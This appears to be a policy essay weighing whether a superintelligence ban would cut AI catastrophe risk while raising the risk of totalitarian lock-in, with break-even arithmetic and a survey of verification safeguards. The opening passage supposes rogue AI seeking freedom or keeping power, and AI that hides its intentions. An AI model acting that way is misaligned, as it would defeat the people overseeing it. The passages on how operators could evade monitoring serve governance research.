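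Some AI takeovers would be more permanent than others. Hostile AI might kill everyone, but the economist Robin Hanson has argued that rogue AI systems would mainly want freedom, such as the right to own property and choose their work. If he is right, humans might lose their dominance but keep some bargaining power. But if the AI systems in charge wanted to stay in power, they could use the same stored goals, redundant copies and constant checking that would preserve a human tyranny.

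### A pause that never ends

A ban could also do lasting harm without a tyrant if it stayed in force. Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would hold back advanced AI for at least ten years longer than an unregulated market would, with no fixed end date. Some moratoriums ended quickly, such as the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research that scientists began in 1974. Others lasted, and Barnett's examples include bans on human cloning and the 1958 halt to above-ground nuclear tests, which became a treaty in 1963. The nuclear test halt is a weaker example because the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the two sides had to negotiate again.

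Barnett describes how a temporary pause could become indefinite. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months, which turned into a plan to close every plant. An AI pause might also be extended because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, especially one that could hide its intentions. The longer a pause lasted, the larger the sudden jump in AI ability would be when it ended, so governments would have a growing reason to extend it.

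Barnett then argues that only a world government could sustain such a pause for long. Countries have failed to eliminate tax havens, though nearly all of them would gain from doing so, and a country that defected from an AI pause could become far richer than any tax haven. Training would also keep getting cheaper. Barnett cites estimates that a run of 10^24 operations might be enough for human-level AI, and puts the 2023 cost of that much computing at about $1 million. Even if a ban made computer hardware eleven times more expensive, about a decade of ordinary progress would cancel the increase. To stop algorithms from improving as well, governments would need to police ordinary research and publication. He concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, though he calls this uncertain.

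The damage could outlast the pause. Barnett compares it with East Germany, where voters still differ from those in the west decades after communist rule ended. He also describes an extreme case, which he does not find particularly plausible, in which people living under the world government come to see a lack of technical progress as natural, nobody ever builds advanced AI, and some other disaster eventually kills everyone. He says he would prefer a police state to a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he did not think the evidence in 2023 came close to showing that one was imminent.

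One commenter replied that people and governments would almost certainly abandon a pause before accepting totalitarianism, so a pause would raise the risk only slightly. The commenter added that most of the benefit would come from a limited pause anyway. Barnett answered that about a quarter of the world's people already lived in closed autocracies, which hold no real elections for national leaders, and that political units have grown larger throughout history. Neither point shows that citizens of free countries would accept a harsh government for the sake of an AI ban.

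Another commenter, who wants a moratorium, accepted restrictions with no end date but disputed what they would cover. In this commenter's view, governments would permit each kind of AI once experts had judged it safe, much as states that ban nuclear test explosions still allow laboratory work on nuclear power. Barnett said that he had no objection to permanent safety rules and that he opposed a complete halt to building the technology.

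Scher and colleagues fall between these positions. They want a halt that could last for decades, but they suggest conditions for ending it, including a research field with years of success on alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods work. Written conditions make it harder to extend a halt out of habit. They do not fully answer Barnett, who doubts that anybody could meet such conditions within decades, or perhaps centuries. If the conditions were never met, the halt would be permanent in practice, even if it had been described as temporary.

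Hanson has raised a different worry about the world government that Barnett thinks a long pause would need. When many governments exist, one that goes mad usually destroys only itself, but a single government with enough control to destroy civilization would have to stay sane for as long as it exists. Hanson compares it to a person whose mood changes each month and who dies in any month when it turns suicidal. To live 83 years, that person has to get through about a thousand months, and for an even chance of doing so, the risk must be below about 0.07 percent a month. Likewise, a regime needs a yearly risk below about 0.07 percent for an even chance of surviving a thousand years.

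Critics of this argument reply that governments have more safeguards than moods do, since a destructive idea usually has to keep its support for years before it becomes policy. They add that the most likely cause of mass destruction is war between countries, which a world government would end. *Singleton*, a post on the benefits and risks of one world government, similarly predicts that a single government would reduce the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and dangerous technology, but names a stable tyranny as the important exception.

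Caplan fears a world regime that never ends, while Hanson fears one whose collapse kills everyone. A collapse rate counts both the collapses that free people and those that kill them. At a rate of 1 percent a year, a world tyranny would almost certainly end within a thousand years. If one in twenty such collapses destroyed humanity, the chance of a permanent loss would be about 5 percent, more than a thousand times the chance that the regime would last the full thousand years.

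## Combining probability, permanence and severity

An analyst weighing a ban needs to estimate how much it would lower the chance of AI catastrophe, how much it would raise the chance of totalitarian lock-in, and how bad lock-in would be compared with catastrophe. Depending on that comparison, a percentage point of lock-in risk might matter ten times as much as a percentage point of catastrophe risk, or a tenth as much.

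### How bad lock-in is compared with extinction

Toby Ord and 80,000 Hours put a truly perpetual dystopia in the same class as extinction, because either would deprive later generations of a good future.

Scher and colleagues think tyranny is less bad than an AI catastrophe because people can survive it, and even Caplan and Barnett would risk it if a catastrophe were otherwise clearly coming. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, supply another reason, although they write about world governance in general. They argue that global institutions would make extinction less likely by preventing wars between great powers, slowing arms races and helping countries cooperate against pandemics. They expect a voluntary union of states to give much the same protection as a single world state. If a tyrannical world state also gave this protection, its subjects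 would be more likely to have descendants who could overthrow it.

Others fear that a lasting tyranny could be worse than extinction because of the suffering it would involve. The former adviser on chip exports who rejects the comparison between chips and uranium thinks a permanently authoritarian future could plausibly be worse than no future.

One formula covers all of these views. Let f be the share of humanity's expected future spent under the regime. Let w be the value of a year under it, on a scale where an ordinary year is worth 1 and a year no better than being dead is worth 0. If extinction destroys all of the future's value, then lock-in is r times as bad as extinction, where r = f × (1 − w).

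The value of f depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. Jebari and Adler calculate that if the risk stayed at that level every century, the total risk over 1,000 years would be 84 percent. At that rate, humanity could expect to last only about 550 more years, and a 500-year tyranny starting now would take up roughly 60 percent of the expected future. According to the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Jebari and Adler defend, the risk will become very low after a few centuries. If humanity then lasted a million years, the same tyranny would take up 0.05 percent.

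| Whose future counts, and how long the regime lasts | r if a year under it is worth half an ordinary year | r if it is worth nothing | r if it is as bad as an ordinary year is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now, under a regime that outlives them | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Everyone, with a 500-year regime and a million-year future | 0.00025 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Everyone, with a 500-year regime and a one-in-six risk each century | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
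| Everyone, under a regime that lasts as long as humanity | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

If only people now alive count, permanence makes no difference. Someone who will be dead in forty years is equally badly off whether the regime lasts sixty years or a million. Most people who lived under Stalin or Mao preferred living to dying, which suggests that r is below 1 on this view. If later generations count too, how long the regime lasts matters far more than how cruel it is. In a million-year future, a permanent regime is 2,000 times as bad as one that falls after 500 years.

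The formula treats AI catastrophe as extinction, although the term also covers a loss of control that leaves people alive. If half of all AI catastrophes left people alive and reasonably well off, the average catastrophe would be about half as bad as extinction to someone who cares mainly about people's welfare. Every r in the table would then double.

### The break-even rule

Suppose lock-in is *r* times as bad as an AI catastrophe, and a ban lowers the chance of catastrophe by *a* percentage points but raises the chance of lock-in by *t* points. The ban lowers the expected loss if *a* > *t* × *r*.

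The table shows four cases. The numbers are illustrations, and t in particular is a guess.

| a | t | The ban lowers expected loss if | Change in expected loss if r = 1 | Whose position it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 | r is below 45 | Falls by 44 points | Yudkowsky and Soares, who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone |
| 4 | 1 | r is below 4 | Falls by 3 points | People who accept Ord's 10 percent estimate for AI |
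| 0.3 | 1 | r is below 0.3 | Rises by 0.7 points | Skeptics about AI catastrophe who fear the enforcers, as Caplan does |
| 0.3 | −1 | r has any value | Falls by 1.3 points | People who doubt that AI will kill everyone but fear that a few people will use it to seize power |

In the first case, the risk without a ban is 90 percent and the ban halves it. Someone with these beliefs should want the ban even if lock-in is forty times as bad as extinction. The second case is the earlier example, in which the risk without a ban is 10 percent and the ban cuts it by 40 percent, to 6 percent. In this case the ban is the better choice unless lock-in is more than four times as bad as AI catastrophe, which requires a regime that is long-lasting and worse than death for most of its subjects.

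The third case assumes a 2 percent baseline risk, the median superforecaster's estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2100, and a ban that removes 15 percent of that risk. The ban does more expected harm than good unless r, the badness of permanent totalitarianism relative to an AI catastrophe, is below 0.3. A skeptic who counted all future generations could still support the ban if they expected any tyranny to fall within a few centuries. A skeptic who counted only people now alive would have to think that life under the regime was worth at least 70 percent of an ordinary life.

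In the last case, the ban prevents more tyranny than it causes, so t is negative and the rule holds for any r. Believing that tyranny is worse then strengthens the case for the ban instead of weakening it. But t can be −1 only if the chance of lock-in without a ban is at least 1 percent. 80,000 Hours estimates that chance at about 0.3 percent, in which case a ban could lower it by 0.3 points at most. On the same estimate, a rise of one point would more than quadruple the risk, so the first three cases already assume a rather dangerous ban.

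The rule also leaves out what humanity would lose by going without superintelligence. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence could reduce most other existential risks, so a delay would leave people exposed for longer to dangers such as engineered diseases. He concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the sum of the other existential risks, and to raise it otherwise. If b is the added loss from going without superintelligence, the rule becomes a > t × r + b.

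For a ban that never ends, b could be large. In *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 percent, and the chance that humanity would be dead or in steep decline within a century if it never got AI at more than 50 percent. Part of the second figure should count for less, because decline is less bad than extinction. Alexander also expected the dangers of going without AI to take generations to become critical, and he thought short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much to those dangers.

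### Bostrom's paper on timing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) sets aside future generations and calculates what people already alive would lose if superintelligence were delayed. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured aging, they would die as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, the launch still raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for x up to about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

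Developers could also wait while researchers made the technology safer. Suppose the initial risk is p and declines at a continuous rate s, and people die at a yearly rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it. The wait that maximizes life expectancy is then

T = (1/s) × ln[p(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. If researchers remove 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is zero for an initial risk of 5 percent, eight months for 20 percent, 9.4 years for 50 percent and 15.5 years for 95 percent. If the risk never falls, waiting is pointless, so developers should launch at once even at 95 percent, and never at 99 percent. Somebody nearly as pessimistic as Yudkowsky could therefore use this model, which counts every death during a delay, to defend a ban of about 15 years.

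In Bostrom's model, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years if people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before. A much better quality of life after the launch shortens the waits. He also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can test a system that is ready to launch, so he favors reaching that point quickly and then pausing for a few months or years, when a pause achieves the most.

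The short waits depend partly on an unrealistic death rate. Bostrom converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, but most people die late in life. About 170,000 people die each day, which amounts to only about 0.8 percent of the world's population each year. With that rate in the formula, the best wait for an initial risk of 20 percent and 10 percent yearly progress rises from eight months to more than ten years.

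None of Bostrom's numbers includes the risk of tyranny. He discusses it separately, in a list of fourteen ways that a pause could backfire. In one of them, governments build a strong control apparatus to enforce the pause and the future shifts "in a more totalitarian direction". He then compares three kinds of pause:

- A leading developer could use up its lead on extra precautions. This would need no enforcers, and it would end when a rival caught up.
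- One government could impose a moratorium. Bostrom thinks this would increase the danger that the armed forces take over AI development or that leaders use AI to seize more power.
- Governments could agree on an international prohibition. If it covered all new frontier systems and inspectors could verify compliance, it might avoid some of those dangers. But it would be more likely to become permanent, and the enforcement regime might eventually lead to a global totalitarian system.

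Bostrom gives no probability for that last outcome, but his comparison suggests that an international ban could make one kind of tyranny less likely and another more likely, so even the sign of t is uncertain. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader replied that controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons have not led to totalitarianism.

### Replies to Bostrom

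Most of the criticism concerned Bostrom's decision to count only people now alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Haggstrom objects that people care about future generations and about many things besides their own well-being. He guesses that an average person would refuse even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone built superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom does not discuss consent.

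Haggstrom also feared that policymakers would read the paper as a recommendation. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, but some readers drew a policy conclusion from it anyway. For example, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper in his newsletter *Import AI 445* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

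Bostrom told his online critics that he would not defend this narrow perspective as correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, like a caucus in a "moral parliament", and worth studying separately for that reason. He added that voters and governments also give little weight to people who might exist in the distant future. One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

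To test how much the result depends on ignoring future generations, another reader reran the model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. For an initial risk of 20 percent and 10 percent yearly progress, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, while life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. Launching at once was no longer recommended in any case in the table. If people gave up half, every wait was at least 28 years.

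The same reader pointed out that the simplest model treats a 97 percent chance of killing everyone the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people, so it would also justify killing 97 percent to give the rest 1,400 years of life. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, which does not make such a risk acceptable. He also thought killing people by lottery might differ morally from allowing technology to advance.

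The model also omits outcomes worse than death. One reader feared that powerful people would align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. Another answered that servitude would have no economic purpose once machines did everything better than people. The reply was that powerful people want to feel dominant regardless of the economics. Including such a tyranny in the model would count against an early launch.

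Bostrom's advice to pause late is also open to question. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory whose computing power keeps growing while it pauses, so that it can catch up afterward. In its main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.028 to the total exposure to danger, because the early model is fairly harmless to keep running, and later reduces it by 0.201. A pause that begins more than about 13 months in raises the risk. This result depends on danger growing only in proportion to the speed of progress. If danger grew faster, the rush to catch up could cancel the benefit of pausing early.

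### Mistakes in the arithmetic

Permanence should be counted in either t or r, but not both. 80,000 Hours' 0.3 percent estimate covers only regimes that entrench themselves indefinitely. An analyst who multiplies it by the small chance that a regime lasts a thousand years has discounted for permanence twice, which brings the estimated risk of lock-in close to zero. A sign of this mistake is a word such as "stable" or "lasting" in the definition of the probability, followed by a separate factor for duration later in the calculation. Critics of a ban make the reverse mistake if they take the chance of any coup, such as Davidson's 10 percent, and assume that every coup leads to permanent tyranny.

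Ord's 10 percent estimate for AI catastrophe covers a century, while Caplan's 5 percent estimate for permanent totalitarianism covers a thousand years. Comparing them directly makes totalitarianism look half as likely as AI catastrophe, but when both estimates cover a century, it is only about a twentieth as likely. People who make this mistake usually give a probability without stating the period it covers.

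Comparing a 10 percent chance of AI catastrophe with a 0.3 percent chance of lock-in is a different error, because both are overall probabilities and the rule uses changes in probability. If a poorly designed ban removed only a fiftieth of the AI risk and doubled the lock-in risk, a would be 0.2 and t would be 0.3. The ban would then lower the expected loss only if r were below about 0.67, even though AI catastrophe was more than thirty times as likely as lock-in before the ban. Such comparisons usually omit what would happen without the ban.

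False precision is the easiest mistake to overlook, because the arithmetic is correct. In the second case in the table, with r = 1, the ban prevents four times as much expected loss as it adds. Suppose that a, t and r could each be three times too high or too low, as Ord says of his own estimates. If all three errors pushed the ratio the same way, it could be anywhere from 0.15 to 108. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the ratio would still typically range from about 0.6 to 27, so the ban might do more harm than good. Reporting only that the ban lowers expected loss by "3.0 points" hides this uncertainty. Bostrom advised his own readers not to fixate on his numbers, and one of them found that a table listed a wait of 14.3 years where the formula gives 31.4.

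### Whether expected value is the right rule

Expected value works well for decisions that people face many times with known odds, such as how to design an airbag. A ban on superintelligence would be a single decision based on guessed odds, and the possible losses are so large that even a tiny probability of them can determine the result.

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) calculates that if humanity lasts a million years, with 8 billion people alive at a time and each living 80 years, about 100 trillion people will live in the future. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction, which most people would laugh at, then has an expected loss of 100 million lives. Haggstrom has long been uneasy about such calculations. He quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. In 2016, Haggstrom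 warned that politicians might take this claim literally.

Huemer's arithmetic does not favor either side, because a one-in-a-million chance that a ban leads to perpetual tyranny would also carry an enormous expected loss, and anyone can make up a probability that small. But counting future people does change how harmful a delay looks. Cutting the risk of extinction by four percentage points would save about 330 million people now alive, on average. During a ten-year ban, about 620 million people would die at today's rate, and superintelligence might have saved many of them. Such a ban could therefore do more harm than good for people alive now. If Huemer's future generations are included, the same cut in risk would save 4 trillion lives on average, and the deaths during the delay hardly affect the result.

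The rule is still useful for finding which conclusions hold even when the estimates are far off. In the first case, with a = 45, it would still favor the ban if a were three times too high and both t and r were three times too low. The conclusions in the second and third cases would not hold under errors of that size. For most people in the debate, then, the calculation cannot settle the question, but it can show them which estimate they most need to improve.

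One cautious alternative is to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This gives no answer here, because AI catastrophe and permanent tyranny are both possible with a ban and without one. A weaker rule, to avoid large risks that people do not understand, has the same problem. Nobody understands the risks of superintelligence well, or the risks of a worldwide ban, which has never been enforced on a technology as useful as AI.

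The principle of keeping options open gives clearer advice, because governments can lift a ban and build superintelligence later, but nobody could undo an extinction. This favors waiting whenever people expect to learn something important in the meantime. In one scenario of Bostrom's model, letting developers respond to safety test results lengthened the average pause before launch from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, good results let developers launch about two years sooner on average, at a slightly higher risk but with a better expected outcome. Bostrom notes that tests are valuable only if decision-makers will act on them.

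Waiting also causes irreversible losses, since people who die during a delay will never benefit from what comes after it. A ban keeps options open only while somebody can end it, so it would close them off too if its enforcers could block repeal or if the halt became permanent through habit. The same principle that favors a pause over an early launch therefore counts against a ban that only its enforcers could lift.

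## Changing the ban to lower both risks

Wiener's "smart" airbag reduced one danger without increasing another, and a ban on superintelligence might be improved in the same way. In the critics' account, emergency monitoring is put to new uses, then captured, and finally leads to a regime that no outside power can resist. A safeguard that blocks any of these steps lowers the risk of lock-in, but most safeguards also make it easier to cheat on the ban. By the break-even rule, a safeguard that cuts the risk of lock-in by 0.5 points but raises the risk of AI catastrophe by 0.3 points is worth adding if lock-in is more than 0.6 times as bad as catastrophe.

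### Monitoring chips and sites

If inspectors do not collect information about people, officials cannot later find new uses for it. Inspectors who know only where chips are and how heavily they are used cannot give a government a list of dissidents. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), also want companies to build AI data centers apart from ordinary ones and from military sites, so that close monitoring of AI reveals less about other computing and military work.

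A recent experiment suggests that simple readings from a chip can help reveal secret training runs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that looks for these runs using nine measurements Nvidia chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. The measurements are taken once a second, which does not slow the chip, and they contain no code, model or data.

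Even rare errors would be a problem in a large data center. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent jobs, a center that ran 10,000 of them a day would have about 100 false alarms. Inspectors who opened every one would soon be reading a lot of private work.

This safeguard also does not show inspectors what people do with existing models. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that limits on training are not enough on their own. If existing models can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors who measure only power and temperature will miss that work. The safeguard fails entirely once people can do dangerous training on home computers.

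### Checking compliance without reading content

The former adviser on US chip exports found no technical method that exposes dangerous uses of chips while keeping the rest private, and knew of no meaningful precedent for one in the history of computing.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya published by MIRI, describes a method that comes close. Suppose Chinese inspectors want to check an American data center.

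1. The two sides isolate a group of AI servers so that all data enters and leaves through a few cables. A small device on each cable, called a network tap, records the traffic.
2. The tap converts each batch of traffic into a hash, a short code computed from the data. The same data always gives the same hash, any change gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly work backward from the hash to the data.
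3. The inspectors receive only the hashes. A glass splitter in the outgoing cable gives the American operator a copy of everything the tap sends, so it can confirm that nothing else is leaking out. The operator keeps the original traffic and a list of what each stretch of it was.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random and demand the data behind them. The operator feeds that data into a sealed room inside its own data center, which holds at least three small computer clusters. The operator trusts one, the inspectors trust another, and a third party trusts the last.
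5. Each cluster checks that the data produces the recorded hashes and then reruns the computation. If the operator described a step in training a new model as a chatbot's answer, the results will not match.
6. The clusters compare their verdicts, and a message leaves the room only if they agree. If all is well, it need contain nothing beyond the hashes that passed.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of exposing an operator who misreported one record in a thousand, however many records there were. They think that their version of the tap could serve data centers with more than 100,000 chips, and that a few engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

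Nobody has yet tested the whole system. An operator could hide data inside a model's answers, because rerunning a model does not always give exactly the same words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a center with 200,000 chips could smuggle out a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. They expect exact reruns to close most of this gap. Guards would also have to make sure that no hidden radio or extra cable bypassed the taps. The method does not cover data centers unknown to inspectors. Cankaya, replying to a commenter on the draft, called this an important problem with a more political than technical solution.

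Zero-knowledge proofs are further off. They let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else, so an operator could in principle prove that it broke no rule. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, found that such proofs still needed enormous extra computing power. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* still put the cost for the largest models orders of magnitude above what companies could bear. Proving which version of a model is running is easier, and participants in the *AViD Workshop 2026* considered it feasible with current methods. Inspectors could use that to confirm that a data center runs only old, permitted models, without seeing anyone's conversations.

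This work mostly answers the adviser about a ban on training. Inspectors can look for training in power readings and send the doubtful cases to the sealed room, where no human reads them. The adviser is still largely right about a ban on dangerous uses of existing models, because software can recognize a dangerous request only by reading it, even if no person outside the room ever does.

The method also isn't designed to protect users from their own government. Cankaya designs it for two hostile governments, and treats each government and its companies as one colluding party. The American operator's secrets are safe from China, but an American user's messages stay in the operator's archive for as long as the agreement requires, the opposite of Plan A's "zero data retention" privacy rule. Cankaya wants a long archive so that inspectors can re-examine old records with better software, and wants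 screening programs that the two sides can change without new hardware. In principle, the captured evidence would allow screening for any governance objective, so if both governments agreed to search for dissidents, the sealed room could be used for that too. A fixed, published list of permitted checks and a short limit on storage would reduce the danger, but inspectors would miss some violations that only later software could recognize.

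### Requiring several parties to consent

Bostrom proposes "structured transparency" as a safeguard for his surveillance system. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system operated, and each decision-maker would receive only the information needed for that decision, with names removed where possible. He sees no fundamental technical barrier to a system that does its official job well and somewhat resists other uses, but he leaves open whether anyone would achieve this in practice.

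Requiring several parties to approve makes capture harder, because a faction would need to control all of them. If three parties each had a 10 percent chance of approving an abuse and decided independently, the chance that all three would approve would be 0.1 percent. But frightened people tend to agree, so after an attack that terrified all three, the chance of joint approval might be close to the chance that a single party would approve. The parties should therefore differ in what they fear and whom they answer to. A security agency, a court and an opposition party would provide much more protection than two security agencies and a defense ministry.

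*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a small processor to each AI chip to enforce agreed rules. Two blocs that distrust each other could each make their own version and install both, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. The paper also discusses rule changes that need every approver's consent, updates that expire, and a baseline set of rules that acts as a bill of rights. A country outside both blocs could trust such chips as long as it trusted the blocs not to collude.

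Every extra veto also protects cheaters, because a party that is hiding a project, or is merely slow, can block an urgent inspection. The delay matters little if a dangerous training run takes months, but a great deal if it takes days.

### Enforcement by rival states

Bryan Caplan's main fear is a totalitarian regime with no country outside its control, which would require a single enforcer. If the United States and China each monitored the other's compliance with the ban, each would remain outside the other's control. According to *If you can't trust, then verify*, American inspectors were stationed outside a Russian missile factory for two decades and X-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russians did the same in Utah. This is a good precedent because the inspections did not give either country control of the other.

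The drawback is weaker enforcement, because neither rival can order the other to stop. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development while watching each other for secret advances. Cooperation holds as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the deal. As computing power grows during the pause, a cheater can reach the frozen frontier faster, leaving the other country less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation lasts until month 18.9. Limiting chip production would slow the growth in computing power, but it means controlling more factories.

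Rivalry between states does little to protect the people inside them, as critics of Plan A pointed out. A surveillance system can still be harmful when many bodies share it, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes fragmented systems as an authoritarian risk that gets too little scrutiny. Two rivals that settled into a comfortable partnership would look a lot like Caplan's blocs dividing up the world.

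### Expiry dates and votes to renew

An expiry date counters the tendency to keep emergency powers. It matters more for a treaty than for most laws, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a member usually has no right to leave a treaty that has no terms for withdrawal or termination. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found that none of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed listed conditions for ending the whole treaty.

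A fixed term followed by a vote is easy to check and has plenty of precedents. But Finke warns that developers who expected the ban to lapse could spend its last months preparing to race, and that everyone with money at stake would know when to lobby. He recommends a fixed period during which a new organization works out the conditions for safe development. He also notes that companies would try to meet any condition only on paper, while others might try to keep the limits after they were no longer needed.

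Most of these problems come from ending the ban and the monitoring on the same day. An agreement could instead keep the training ceiling until governments voted to raise it, but let powers to inspect sites, question researchers or disable chips lapse every year or two unless legislatures renewed them. Developers would gain nothing from waiting for a particular date, and officials would still have to defend each power in public. This gives up some protection, because the ceiling would be unenforceable if no legislature renewed the powers. It also fails if renewal becomes routine, as it did for almost two years in France after the Paris attacks.

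### Courts, publication and whistleblowers

A secret American court approved the bulk collection of phone records, and it took Edward Snowden, newspapers and other courts together to end it. A ban needs courts that hear both sides, publish their reasoning and can order officials to delete data. It also needs regularly published figures on inspections, refusals and the use of emergency powers, so that outsiders can notice early if the ban is being used for a new purpose.

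Software can make this easier. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which the parties could inspect the code that would do the checking. A human inspector remembers what they see, but people can read a program line by line to confirm that it keeps and sends nothing extra. If governments published the code, citizens could also see what it searched for.

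Openness also helps evaders, because they can read the same publications. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that research on verification could guide evaders and that others could use the methods to cause harm. Relying on courts could give a violator time to finish a training run before a judge rules, though a judge can also order the machines stopped first and hear the case afterward.

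A ban needs to protect whistleblowers who report abuses by its enforcers, as well as those who report violations. Advocates usually think of an engineer who reports a hidden cluster, but an inspector who reports that a colleague is copying an opposition party's files needs at least as much protection, and the people he accuses may be the ones who grant it. Asylum in a rival member state would help, unless that state is also misusing inspections.

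### What a captured system could still do

A regime that seizes the system can repeal the renewal votes, replace the judges and arrest the whistleblowers. A commenter on *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* similarly argued that little separates monitoring that preserves privacy from monitoring that destroys it, and that some people will exploit any chance to move from one to the other. MIRI's governance team, which wrote the post, counts the loss of privacy for the sake of AI governance, or under its guise, among the worst ways to fail. The post suggests checking how models run instead of collecting users' chats.

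The objection is correct about legal safeguards, which a captured government can remove with a signature. Some other safeguards take much longer to undo. If the ban never creates an archive, for example, a later regime has none to seize. A regime that inherited only a register of chip locations would have to build almost everything it needed to watch its citizens, just as it would have without a ban. If it instead inherited Cankaya's taps, years of stored messages and a programmable sealed room, it could start watching them within days.

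Hardware made by rivals falls in between. Aarne and Petrie want their devices to disable themselves when someone tampers with them, so a regime that tried to remove the rules would risk losing the chips, and the other bloc would probably notice. This protection depends on a rival still existing, because a single world government would eventually control both factories and the second processor would then offer no protection.

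The designer of a system to enforce the ban should ask how long a hostile government would need to turn it against citizens, and whether anyone could see it happening. Legal safeguards are useful because most governments that abuse surveillance have not overthrown the constitution. But these safeguards should not be the only barrier to police access to the data.

### Building in calm or in a crisis

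Bostrom argues that a well-intentioned surveillance project need not increase the overall risk of totalitarianism, even if the project itself carries a significant risk, because a careful project started in calm times might prevent a worse one that frightened officials would start in a crisis. Agreements can take decades to negotiate and a reliable monitoring system takes years to build, but a new danger might leave only days to respond.

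One objection to building the system early is that people would live for years with something that somebody could capture, perhaps to prepare for a crisis that never came. Whether building early is safer depends partly on how likely a crisis is without it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a careful system built early has a 1 percent chance of leading to lock-in, while one built during a crisis has a 5 percent chance. If the chance of a crisis is 40 percent, waiting carries a 2 percent risk of lock-in, and building early halves it. If the chance of a crisis is only 10 percent, waiting carries a 0.5 percent risk, and building early doubles it.

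This assumes that the careful system fully replaces the harsh one. If governments would discard the safeguards in half of crises, building early prevents only half of the 2 percent risk while adding a 1 percent risk of its own, so the advantage disappears. A finished system might make things worse, because panicking officials could extend it faster than they could build a new one.

AI adds another reason to start early. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer AI advances before an agreement, the harder it becomes to monitor, so a late ban would need to be harsher from its first day. They suggest introducing their proposed agreement in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build confidence between governments.

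Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that harsh rule may itself produce people who want to destroy civilization. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence, and the people most likely to build superintelligence are ambitious rather than suicidal. But he also proposes mapping in advance which technologies are dangerous, so that governments can restrict only those. This approach would also suit a ban that lists specific kinds of AI research.

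Some parts of a monitoring system are more dangerous than others, even when unused. Governments could register chips, test network taps and agree on inspection rules now, since these steps take years and would be of little use to a secret police. They could wait to build archives of users' messages until someone showed that a ban could not work without them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues at Oxford, similarly argues that near-term research and preparation would make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to security.

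### A checklist, applied to MIRI's draft

The table puts the questions from this section to the November 2025 agreement by Scher and colleagues.

| Question | What the draft provides | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do inspectors watch machines and not people? | They measure power, heat and network traffic at declared sites, but they also interview researchers and track where former AI developers work. | Mostly |
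| Can they check compliance without reading content? | They may examine all the code and data for training runs above 10^22 operations, though they may not take data away. The technical body can change the methods for checking other chip use. | Partly |
| Must independent parties consent? | The United States and China must agree on most decisions. Nobody who represents citizens or smaller countries has a veto. | Partly |
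| Does a rival remain outside each enforcer's control? | Yes, and each keeps its own intelligence services. | Yes |
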